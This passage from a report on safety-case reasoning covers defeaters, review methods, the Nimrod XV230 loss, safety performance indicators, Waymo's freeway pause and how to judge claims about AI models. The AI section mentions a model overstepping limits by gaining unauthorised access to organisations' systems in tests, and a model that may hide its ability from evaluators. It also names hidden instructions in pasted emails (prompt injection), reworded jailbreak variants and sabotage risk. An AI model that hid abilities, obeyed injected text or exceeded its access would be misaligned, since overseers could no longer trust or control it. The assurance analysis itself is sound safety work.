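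If the manufacturer decides against more trials, it can use the user guide to restrict routine use to room temperature. The operational argument then needs another claim, that patients don't take the pump out into the cold. In winter, that claim may be harder to support than the one about the alarm.

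## Challenging a claim before acceptance and in use

Authors often miss a mismatch between a claim and its evidence, because they know what they meant to write and usually want the claim to be true. Reviewers therefore look for reasons to doubt the claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters, which is a little misleading because many of them turn out to be wrong on examination.

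### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes three forms of challenge. Suppose an author claims that the pump sounds an alarm within 30 minutes of every complete blockage, and supports the claim with 299 successful trials.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. A log from a patient's pump that stayed silent for an hour with its tube completely blocked would rebut this claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, a reviewer may accept all 299 results but point out that every trial took place indoors. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. For example, the testers might have left twelve failed trials out of their report.

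If a rebutting defeater holds up under examination, the claim is false and the author has to change either the claim or the pump. Undercutting and undermining defeaters remove support from a claim that may still be true, so better trials might restore that support.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's GSN standard illustrates undercutting with a vehicle travelling at 80 mph. Someone concludes from this premise that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but then learns that the vehicle is on a private road. The premise is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion. Because most safety arguments are inductive, a reviewer can in theory always find such a circumstance. The standard therefore advises using undercutting with judgement, so that reviewers don't demand a deductive proof that nobody can supply.

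The GSN standard uses these terms inconsistently. Its chapter on review uses them much as above. In its chapter on drawing challenges, a rebuttal is a challenge stated as a claim and then supported, while undercutting means citing evidence directly against part of the argument. The same incident report could therefore count as a rebuttal in one chapter and as undercutting in the other. The working group acknowledges the inconsistency and plans to remove it in the next version. Until then, reviewers should say exactly which claim, inference or document they doubt.

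### "All threats have been identified"

The working group's guidance applies these ideas to a small security argument whose top-level claim is "All threats have been identified". The reasoning is that a team held a structured brainstorm. One supporting sub-claim is that keywords controlled the brainstorm, and the evidence for this is a document that defines the keywords. The other is that the threat register records all threats, and the evidence is the register.

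The working group adds a counter-claim, "A structured brainstorm is not a good approach", which attacks the inference. The reply cites clauses in standards that recommend structured brainstorms as good practice for analysing threats. The second challenge is counter-evidence, a threat that isn't in the register. The reply uses a description of the system's operating environment to argue that this threat isn't realistic there. In the example, both replies defeat the challenges.

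Neither reply should end the challenge. The clauses are a reason to respect the method, but the claim is that this team found every threat, and a team can miss threats even with a good method. A reviewer could make the challenge more specific by asking who took part. If nobody in the room had ever maintained the system, the team could easily have overlooked threats that arise during maintenance. The minutes might also show that the team ran out of time before the last four keywords, which would undermine the evidence that keywords controlled the brainstorm.

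The reply about the unrealistic threat changes the claim. A register that omits a threat doesn't contain all threats, so the author must have meant all realistic ones. The claim should then read: "The register contains every threat that is credible in the operating environment described in document D." Recording the rejected threat and the reason for rejecting it would also be sensible, because a threat that requires touching the machine may be unrealistic in a locked plant but become realistic when the owner moves the machine to a public building.

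The working group doesn't challenge another weakness in the example. The register can't support the claim that it records all threats, because reading it reveals only the threats it contains. Evidence that the register is complete has to come from elsewhere, such as a second team that searches for threats without seeing the first team's list.

### Reviewing an argument in stages

The GSN standard sets out an order for reviewing a whole argument, which it takes from a 2007 paper by Tim Kelly. There are four steps and then an audit of the evidence:

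1. Understand the argument. The reviewer identifies its claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence, and checks that the boxes labelled as claims really contain claims.
2. Check its structure. This exposes circular reasoning, claims without support, evidence that has no role, and fragments that connect to nothing. Software can do some of these checks.
3. Check that the author has written down enough. The reviewer may need to ask for a missing definition, or for an explanation of why some sub-claims support the claim above them.
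4. Try to defeat it. The reviewer asks whether the premises together are strong enough for the conclusion.
5. Audit the evidence. The reviewer checks that each item exists, supports the claim that cites it and comes from a trustworthy source.

The first four steps get progressively harder, and each depends on the one before. If a step fails badly, the reviewer should stop and return the argument to its author. Otherwise they may spend days attacking an inference that looks weak only because the author left a sentence out.

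For the fourth step, the standard lists six attributes to examine. The examples here apply them to the pump.

| Attribute | A challenge to the pump argument |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The claim is about all blockages, but the trials included only complete ones |
| Dependency | Two analyses agree, but both use the same faulty model of the pressure sensor |
| Definition | "Routine use" is so narrow that hardly any patient's day would qualify |
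| Directness | The evidence concerns how programmers wrote the alarm software, not whether the alarm sounds |
| Relevance | The trials used the previous version of the software |
| Robustness | One more late alarm would have put the result outside the limit |

Robustness takes some care to judge because, as the standard points out, a result that barely passes under deliberately pessimistic assumptions may be more convincing than one that passes comfortably under optimistic assumptions. The standard also calls for reviewers to name the problem they found, such as "lack of coverage", because an author can't act on a comment like "insufficient argument".

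The evidence audit comes last in this order, but a reviewer can do part of it at the start. If the claim is that engineers have closed every hazard in the log, anyone can check the log for open hazards. A few such checks help the reviewer judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence, because mistakes in one piece are a reason to doubt the others. Under the standard, the reviewer also considers whether anyone has checked the tools that produced the evidence.

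Reviews are also more useful while the author can still change the system. Regulators seldom approve an unfinished case, so the standard suggests seeking a "non-negative" response, meaning that they see no serious flaw so far. If no regulator is available, a colleague who hasn't worked on the case can take the regulator's role and say what they would find unconvincing.

### Counter-claims and counter-cases

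People who object to one box at a time may never examine the overall conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 therefore also recommends considering counter-claims and counter-cases. A counter-claim is the opposite of a claim, and a counter-case is an argument for the counter-claim.

For the pump, the counter-claim could be "In home use, the alarm misses more than 1% of complete blockages." A reviewer then makes the best possible case for it. The trials used new pumps, but seals stiffen with age. The engineers also blocked the tubes with a clamp, while real blockages build up over hours.

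The counter-case shows that the 299 successes can't discriminate between the claim and the counter-claim for old pumps or gradual blockages, but it doesn't show that the alarm is unreliable. It also shows the engineers which trials to run next, which a general objection that the testing was insufficient wouldn't have done.

### What a successful challenge does to the argument

Version 3 of GSN has a symbol for marking any part of an argument as defeated. In the working group's example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws the challenge, and the mark comes off if someone else defeats the challenge. The standard also allows a team to treat a new challenge as a doubt to be resolved later. The first convention is stricter, and it is better when an approval decision is near, because nobody can then approve the system by forgetting an objection.

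Defeating a sub-claim doesn't automatically defeat the broader claims above it in the tree, because they may have other support. Under the standard, experts decide how far up the defeat reaches and should record their reasons. This will be easier if the author has already marked which sub-claims are necessary, since nobody then has to identify them under pressure to save a project.

Some defeaters stay in the finished case as doubts that the people responsible have accepted. Answered defeaters are also worth keeping. Otherwise the next reviewer will raise them again, and an auditor won't be able to tell a well-tested claim from one that nobody questioned. The working group suggests moving these defeaters and their answers into a separate argument linked to the main diagram, to avoid cluttering it.

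### When to stop

Each reply can provoke another challenge, so a team needs a way to decide when to stop. The working group's guidance describes applying each of a fixed set of guidewords to every part of the argument, then ending the review. As the working group says, this establishes that the team has done enough only if the set of guidewords is complete. Showing that it is complete is the same problem as showing that a hazard list is complete, and it has no better solution here.

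Two reviewers who work separately can compare their findings to estimate roughly how many flaws they both missed. Ecologists developed this method for counting animals, and software inspectors have used it too. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten flaws, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. Together the reviewers have found 16, which leaves about four.

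This estimate is usually too low, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see and reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same ones. A high estimate is still a useful warning. If two reviewers each find ten flaws and only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate is 100 flaws in total, and the argument is far from ready.

Challenges also differ in how much they matter, so a team could reasonably stop when no open defeater would change the decision if it were right. Applying this rule requires reading the open defeaters, which the people who approved the Nimrod safety case had not done.

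### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, most probably after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of the 2009 review of the accident. According to the summary, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

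The danger was already in the hazard list as H73. The people responsible for the aircraft relied on several claims that a reviewer could have challenged.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption among those preparing the Nimrod safety case that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This claim was vague, since it didn't specify which version of the aircraft or what kind of flying it covered. It also lacked support. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, so at most 16 of the 30 years could count as experience with the aircraft in its final form. A reviewer could have asked how many hours the aircraft had flown since 1989, and how often it had refuelled in the air.

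The 30 years also contained evidence against the claim. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had come to seem normal. FlightGlobal reports that in the mid-1980s, flight tests of a different Nimrod model identified the risk of fuel meeting a hot pipe, and that the RAF took no corrective action on XV230's fleet. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The review concluded that this should have been a "wake up call". A duct failure probably didn't cause the loss of XV230, but the rupture was a good reason to re-examine every hazard involving the ducts.

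A second claim was that an explosion in the dry bay was "improbable". Army Technology reports that Baber, who led a project team that analysed the hazards with BAE Systems, later said that the grade should have been higher and that a higher grade would have led to further action. "Improbable" can be precise if a table gives it a range of frequencies. The reviewer could then have asked which leak records put this explosion inside that range.

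BAE Systems also gave the false impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had properly completed its task. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, and H73 was in both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. A reviewer could have discovered that the task was unfinished by asking how many hazards were still open.

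The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". That was false too, and reading about the bay would have been enough to raise doubts. Haddon-Cave says that the safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system there, although fuel and very hot pipes were close together. The obvious question was what the crew could do if a fire started, and the answer was nothing, because they couldn't reach it.

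None of these questions needed an advanced method. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the project team failed to read them carefully. According to Haddon-Cave, the safety case passed during a slide presentation. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base, who were the people most likely to have said that the aircraft leaked, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

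BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility for failings in how the company applied its procedures, and apologises for them.

Haddon-Cave also blames the way people used diagrams. He had seen GSN charts yards long, and he warns that there is "a false comfort in complexity". His account of the notation is a little confused, because he describes its top-level goal as that of a fault-tree analysis, a different technique. But his warning matches one from Kelly, who helped develop GSN. Kelly's list of common traps includes the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which only refers the reader to the hazard log when the real situation is less tidy. In the Nimrod's case, a reader who followed such a reference would have found H73 open in the log as BAE Systems left it.

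### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who tested independently written programs with John Knight, thinks the problem has a more basic cause than careless work. She believes that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember information that supports what you already believe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes her proposal that certifying a system should consist "in attempting to show that it is unsafe".

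The working group accepts much of this. It says that authors usually collect and analyse the supporting evidence, while nobody builds an equally careful argument from the opposing evidence. Several official definitions add to the problem by requiring a safety case to show that a system is safe. The British nuclear regulator's definition is better because it requires a description of the risks and the reasonably practicable measures against them.

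Other biases can add to the effect. People tend to check unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, and to reject new information that contradicts a settled view. The second tendency is a particular danger for an author who has spent years on a safety case. The rupture on XV227 occurred after years of work on the safety case, when its authors already had a settled view.

The working group first replies to Leveson that looking only for danger could produce a negative bias instead. This is true, but too little suspicion can kill people, which is worse than delaying a good system. The group is more persuasive when it argues that a safety case can succeed without establishing its top-level claim. It is valuable for a regulator to learn from a safety case that the system can't yet be shown to be safe. But few companies would pay for a safety case and then publish that result.

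Its other proposal is to argue both sides, as lawyers do in court. The working group considers it unimportant whether this is done in one balanced case or in separate "safe" and "unsafe" cases. The comparison with a court counts against this view, because in court different people argue the two sides and each wants to win. An author who writes both sides is likely to overlook the same things in each, and the group itself says that it is hard to criticise your own thinking. Separate authors cost more, so it would make sense to require them at least for hazards that could kill.

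Haddon-Cave drew a different conclusion from the Nimrod. He called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them under the name "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, with the people who operate and maintain the equipment playing a major part in writing them. He agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled".

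The change of name probably matters least, because a team can assume that the risks are under control as easily as it can assume that an aircraft is safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, still uses the old name, but has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. Involving maintainers is a stronger remedy, because they know things that authors in an office don't, and their own lives may depend on whether the aircraft is safe.

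Leveson is right about the incentive, but her objection applies less well to the few safety cases that state what would refute each claim and in which someone with no stake in approval has looked for that evidence.

### How well reviewers find flaws

There is little good evidence about how many flaws reviewers find, or whether these methods help them find more. The working group calls the use of dialectic argument in assurance cases relatively immature, with few public examples from real projects.

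It cites a study of two accidents, chosen at random, that involved new technology. Both had similar weaknesses, including single points of failure and poor operating procedures. The working group says the accidents clearly demonstrate the benefit of challenging an argument, but this overstates the evidence, because anyone who re-examines an accident knows that something went wrong, and usually what it was. A reviewer working before the accident doesn't know this and has to pick out the fatal weakness from many harmless ones.

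The working group also cites a practitioner's report on eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence by removing doubts one at a time. The report covers seven software-intensive systems in the car, rail and industrial control industries, which shows that people can use the method on real projects. The report also suggests that the method increases confidence in a case, but this is an improvement only if the case deserves more confidence.

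Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and colleagues (2006) surveyed real safety arguments and general works on fallacies. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* lists the fallacies they compiled for engineers who have no training in logic. One is arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has disproved it. "The Nimrod has never exploded, so it won't" is close to this fallacy. The survey shows that fallacies get into real safety arguments, but it doesn't show what proportion of them reviewers catch.

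Language models may help find defeaters. Gohar, Hunter, Lutz and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested them on assurance cases for two systems. The models found known defeaters and some feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. Two systems are too few to estimate a success rate, and models have improved a great deal since. A model can produce objections faster than engineers can check them, so a useful study would also have to measure the time engineers spend on bad ones.

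In a more convincing experiment, researchers would plant known flaws in several safety arguments and randomly assign the arguments to reviewers with and without a method. They could then count the planted flaws each group finds and the sound steps it wrongly rejects. The second count is important because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every flaw.

### Safety performance indicators

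Reviewers can't anticipate everything that will happen in service, so someone has to keep checking claims after approval. *UL 4600*, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. Philip Koopman, who helped develop the standard, ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold shows that the claim is false.

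An ordinary performance measure, such as the average delay before the pump's alarm sounds, has no such link. The average could fall from 12 minutes to 10 while more alarms come dangerously late, as long as the rest come sooner. Even a measure with a target is a safety performance indicator only if missing the target would contradict something in the safety case.

An author can derive an indicator by asking what would refute the claim and how people would notice it in service. For example, if the claim is that, in home use, the alarm sounds within 30 minutes of at least 99% of complete blockages, the manufacturer can count late or missing alarms among confirmed complete blockages. The manufacturer needs another source as well as the pump's own log, such as glucose monitors or an inspection of used tubes, because the log won't show blockages that the sensor missed.

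The threshold for rejecting the claim has to allow for chance. An alarm exactly at the 1% limit would be late ten times in 1,000 blockages on average. If the manufacturer rejects the claim at 18 late alarms, such an alarm would reach 18 only about 1.4% of the time. An alarm that is late for 2% of blockages would reach it about 70% of the time, and one that is late for 3% almost always would. The manufacturer could investigate at a lower number, say 14, without yet treating the claim as false.

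Indicators can test more than the behaviour of a component, as these invented examples show:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds within 30 minutes of at least 99% of complete blockages | Late or missing alarms per 1,000 confirmed blockages | 18 |
| On 1 March, the hazard log contained every credible hazard of home use | Incidents caused by a credible hazard missing from that version of the log | 1 |
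| Patients keep the pump at room temperature for at least 99% of operating hours | Share of all operating hours at other temperatures | More than 1% |

The last claim is about patients. If its threshold is crossed, patients are using pumps in conditions for which the safety case has no evidence, which is useful to know before the first cold winter even if no pump has failed.

Crossing a threshold refutes one claim, but doesn't by itself show that the whole system is unsafe. The manufacturer then has to work out which broader claims depended on the refuted one, as it would after a successful challenge in review. The safety case should also specify who decides what happens next, because an indicator is of little use if the only response is to note the crossing in a monthly report.

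### Waymo's freeway restrictions

A system's behaviour in operation can contradict what was expected of it even when no one is hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

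Nobody crashed in these events, so they leave Waymo's low rate of injury crashes almost unchanged, and an indicator based only on crashes would have missed them. Suppose an operator had claimed, "Our cars do not enter a stretch of freeway that the authorities have closed." The measurement would be the number of entries, with a threshold of one, so the first car to enter the closure would have refuted the claim.

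If the operator had instead claimed that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, it would need to know how many closures they had encountered. It would also have to decide in advance whether several cars entering the same closure count as one failure or several. These entries probably have a common cause, because the cars run similar software and face the same cones and signs. Counting them as independent failures would exaggerate the evidence about how often the software fails at other closures, but counting them as one failure would hide that a single mistake can affect many cars at once.

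An author should consider the car that tried to pass the patrol cars separately, because recognising a closed lane and obeying police officers are different abilities. A fix for one may not improve the other, so each should have its own claim and indicator.

Taking the cars off freeways narrows the conditions of use, much as an author might limit a claim about the pump to room temperature. Whether that is enough depends on what caused the freeway events. City streets have construction zones too, so a reviewer should ask whether the software interprets them the same way. If it does, the freeway events also weaken the support for claims about city streets, even if the cars are going more slowly there.

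*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Until a fix exists, an operator can restrict how it uses the cars or justify accepting the risk, but it can't claim to have removed the defect. Once there is a fix, a claim that could support lifting a restriction would describe how the updated cars behave in the situation that led to the restriction, rather than just say that engineers updated the software. It would also state, before the cars return to the road, what observation would lead the operator to withdraw them again.

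## Writing and judging claims about AI models

A claim about a driverless car concerns a single task, driving, and traffic law describes much of what counts as doing it badly. A large language model responds to whatever users type, including requests to summarise contracts, write software and give medical advice, and no law or standard describes a correct response to every request.

### Why these claims are hard to settle

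An infusion pump has a limited range of dose rates, so engineers can test all of them. Nobody can test every prompt to a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word prompts, most of them nonsense, and real prompts can be thousands of words long. Testers can sample prompts from ordinary use to support a claim about ordinary use. Such a sample doesn't support a claim about misuse, because attackers search for the prompts on which the model fails.

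The model's behaviour also depends on the prompts a company writes, the documents the system retrieves and the tools it can use, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. For example, a model that otherwise only writes text can delete a file if someone connects it to a computer. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may update the model without notice, and the company's safety case then describes a system that its customers no longer use.

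Developers train an AI model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. They don't build it to meet a specification, so testers may disagree about whether a response is a failure. For some tasks, there is no correct answer to compare the response with.

### Five types of claim and what would refute them

*A Structured Approach* sorts claims about AI systems into types, which can overlap. The examples below are slightly reworded from that paper, and the observations that would refute them were added for this report.

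| Type | Example | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | System X is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | None until the author defines "acceptably safe"; then a breach of any criterion |
| Marginal | An AI reviewer and a human evaluate tenders at least as reliably as two humans | More errors on the same tenders, by a margin set in advance |
| Constrained | System X is safe when authorised employees give it text from internal sources | A harmful output while all these conditions hold |
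| Capability-limited | System X cannot connect to the internet | One successful connection |
| Threshold-based | System X meets thresholds T₁ to Tₙ for use in context C | A result beyond any of the thresholds, after allowing for chance |

The marginal claim comes from a pilot project in which a model replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. No bid has a correct score, so the researchers measured how consistently the two reviewers in each pair scored 200 synthetic tenders. They report inconsistency of 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the model, and conclude that the new process is no worse.

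The evidence here is weak. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference amounts to less than one tender. The researchers set a limit of 5%, but they apply it to the difference between the processes in one place and to the 2.8% itself in another. If the limit applies to the difference, a process with 8% inconsistency would also pass. Consistency also doesn't establish the full claim, that the new process is as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, because two reviewers who share a prejudice against small firms could agree with each other and both be wrong.

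The phrase "internal sources" is the weak point in the constrained claim. An employee may paste an outsider's email into an internal file, and the email may contain hidden instructions that the model follows. The author has to decide beforehand whether such a file counts as internal, because otherwise the company can call it external after something goes wrong.

Capability-limited claims can rest on an outside control, such as a network setting, or on the model's own limits. An engineer can inspect the setting, but can only infer from failed attempts that the model lacks an ability. *A Structured Approach* also includes trained refusal among a model's own limits. For refusal, "does not" is better than "cannot", because a model that declines to write harmful code may be able to write it.

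A threshold makes a claim refutable only if the number corresponds to something people can observe. In one of the paper's examples, a system is judged acceptable because its risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The score has no unit, so no number of accidents would contradict it. An auditor can check a claim like "fewer than one wrongly rejected invoice in 1,000" because it states what is being counted.

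### An inability claim, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that its model does not give attackers significant help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* turns this into an argument that the model is unable to help them, even with its safeguards removed. It replaces "help" with "uplift", which means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled type of attacker. In the worked example, uplift means raising someone with technical training but little knowledge of security to the level of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

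The argument first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. For conventional attacks, it involves picking the easiest scenarios that could cause unacceptable harm, choosing test tasks that stand in for them, and comparing the model's score with the apprentice's. The table gives the main sub-claims. The percentages are Barrett and colleagues' estimates of the chance that each doubt would hold up under investigation.

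| Sub-claim, reworded | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no risk of novel attacks | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline | Harm may outpace monitoring (71%); the developer may be reluctant to withdraw a product (67%) |
| The developer has chosen the right scenarios | Risk analysis by outside experts | Serious methods of attack may be secret (69%) |
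| The tasks and pass marks represent real attacks | Experiments with people of known skill; expert opinion | Commercial pressure may bias the choice of tasks (66%); combined scores may miss real abilities (68%) |
| The model did not score above the apprentice | Test results and an independent review of them | None listed |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Test records, audits and extra training on the tasks | Others may know better techniques (62%); attackers may have better training data (73%); the model may hide its ability even from extra training (19%) |

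An experiment would refute the claim about conventional attacks if people without security training reached the apprentice's level on realistic tasks when they used the model. Testing the model alone is not enough, because a model that scores below the apprentice might still help a person reach that level. The template therefore allows for both automated tests and experiments with people, with the caveat that the experiments are expensive and the volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation.

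The definition of uplift doesn't cover the scale or frequency of attacks. If a model let an apprentice launch a hundred times as many attacks of the same quality, the claim would still be true because nobody would have moved up a level. *Safety case template for frontier AI* acknowledges this and calls for a definition that covers both.

The split between conventional and novel attacks also has a gap, although the template treats it as a logical truth that the two cover everything. It defines conventional attacks as well understood and currently observed, and novel ones as using unknown methods. A method that researchers have published but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition. For novel attacks, the template claims "no risk", but monitoring can support only the much weaker claim that "we would notice a new attack and respond within a week". A developer that has published the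 model for anyone to download can't respond by taking every copy offline.

The template dates from 2024, when an inability argument suited most models, but that argument no longer suits the strongest ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests run without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The developer of such a model would do better to claim that the model's safeguards prevent misuse, and to support that claim.

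### How much confidence the cyber argument can carry

Barrett and colleagues estimated the percentages in the table by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy gave a probability, read a summary of the panel's answers and could then revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 earlier forecasting questions, the researchers found this panel better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

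The estimates hardly changed over ten runs, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate, because fifty copies of one model have the same knowledge and make many of the same mistakes. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, which may be why seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%. The estimates are better read as a list of doubts to investigate than as measurements. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a real safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

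The researchers then examined one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and withdrawing the model within one. The argument for this claim has seven parts, including the side-claims. For illustration, the researchers assigned confidence of between 60% and 90% to each part. Multiplying these figures gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts leaves no confidence in it.

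To reach 95% by multiplication, each part would need

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this would be very hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more parts.

Multiplication gives a somewhat low figure here. If detection takes two days but the revision takes only three, the developer still meets the seven-day limit, even though one sub-claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their formulas for general use. But a better formula wouldn't justify 99% confidence that executives will withdraw a profitable product within a day.

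Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to obtain, though trying to produce them improves the safety case. They leave open whether any practical method can give the confidence needed when the possible harms are catastrophic. They recommend that people outside the company look for reasons for doubt, and independent arguments for the same claim might also help.

### Testing the claims in model documentation

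Many new models come with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026) examined the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see which of their claims an outsider could test by typing prompts.

| Statements | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate statements that software extracted | 178 |
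| Safety claims, in the judgement of three researchers | 56 |
| Claims that prompts could test | 29 |
| Claims that a switch from refusing to complying would count against | 11 |
| Of these 11, claims that at least one prompt in the chosen benchmark tested | 9 |
| Of these 9, claims with a confirmed counterexample | 6 |

Prompts could test 20 of the 31 claims about Claude and nine of the 25 about GPT-5.5. Of the 27 claims that prompts couldn't test, 18 concerned hidden behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat, and six concerned a separate component, such as a filter. For the other three, the researchers found no prompt whose answer would settle the claim. Claims about hidden behaviour may be true and well supported, but readers have to trust the company or an auditor, which is the problem Brundage and colleagues described.

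The researchers began with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Claude refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Software then reworded the requests into 1,836 variants, for example by replacing words with synonyms or naming a different social group. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variant.

Automated judges flagged 312 cases as failures, but people confirmed only 19 of them. In about half of the 312, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in most of the others the model hadn't really complied. A critic who relied on the automated judges would have reported 16 times as many failures as people could confirm. The true number may be higher than 19, because nobody checked the cases the judges hadn't flagged.

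The nineteen failures are few, roughly one for every 180 variants of refused requests, but they count against six of the nine claims. An instance of compliance is consistent with some other claims, such as the documented claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". Developers should therefore write "never", "in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts" or "occasionally" according to what they mean.

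The researchers report the remaining three claims as "no counterexample observed" rather than as verified, and list the two claims that had no suitable prompt as not covered. This is good practice because a reader might otherwise mistake untested claims for successful ones.

### "Can" and "reliably does"

A model that can do something often doesn't do it every time. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* ran each of the 312 flagged prompts four more times, and about 80% of the new responses counted as compliant, so the same prompt did not always lead to the same kind of response.

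Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, and testers then require five correct answers in a row to each question. If the model always fails the same 3% of questions, its score stays at 97%. If it has an independent 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, its score falls to about 86%.

"The model can answer these questions" and "the model reliably answers these questions" are different claims. One correct answer to a question supports the claim that the model can answer it. The second claim needs a stated failure rate and enough trials to support it, such as 299 trials without a failure for a limit of 1%. It also needs a stated range of inputs, because a claim that is true of text questions may be false of questions with pictures.

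Which claim matters depends on whether the behaviour is wanted. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to find dangerous doses reliably. For a dangerous ability, occasional success may be enough, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task on 3% of independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A developer who reports that its model fails a dangerous task 97% of the time has therefore not shown that the model is unable to do it. A claim that a model can't do a task should state how many attempts the testers allowed, and they should allow at least as many as a real attacker could make.

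The same arithmetic applies to refusals. A 97% refusal rate may be good enough for a user who asks once by accident, but not against someone who asks a hundred times. But refusals are rarely independent. In one example from the October study, Claude refused to list insults for one ethnic group but listed them for another, and did so in all five runs of the same prompt. Changing the group exposed this failure, which might never have appeared if the original request had only been repeated.

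Differences between models and people are also a reason to be cautious about choosing only the easiest attack scenarios. In the cyber template, the reason for this choice is that a model that can't manage simple attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones. But a task that is simple for people may be hard for a model, so failing it is weaker evidence about the model's other abilities than it would be about a person's.

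### Grading three claims from 2026

Two of the three claims below concern catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. In its sabotage risk report, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is very low catastrophic risk from this model, or a less capable one, automating research and development in any domain. The other claim, from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, concerns a social bias benchmark on which the model sometimes declined to answer questions it could have answered. According to the card, this makes the model less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

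The table grades them against six properties from the checklist for strong claims.

| Property | Sabotage risk | Research automation risk | Biased outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposition | Yes | Yes | No, the sentence makes several assertions |
| Unambiguous | Partly: it identifies the model, but "very low" is not a number | Partly, for the same reason | No: it could cover the benchmark or all outputs |
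| Bounded | Yes: it excludes threats in which people's deliberate harm is central | Weakly: "any domain" is very broad | Only if the benchmark is the limit |
| Refutable | Not without a rejection rule | Not without a rejection rule | Yes, by one stereotyped output |
| Within reach of evidence | Partly, with access to company records | Partly, with access to company records | Yes, by prompting |
| No wider than its support | Disputed in parts | No, according to outside reviewers | Only if the benchmark is the limit |

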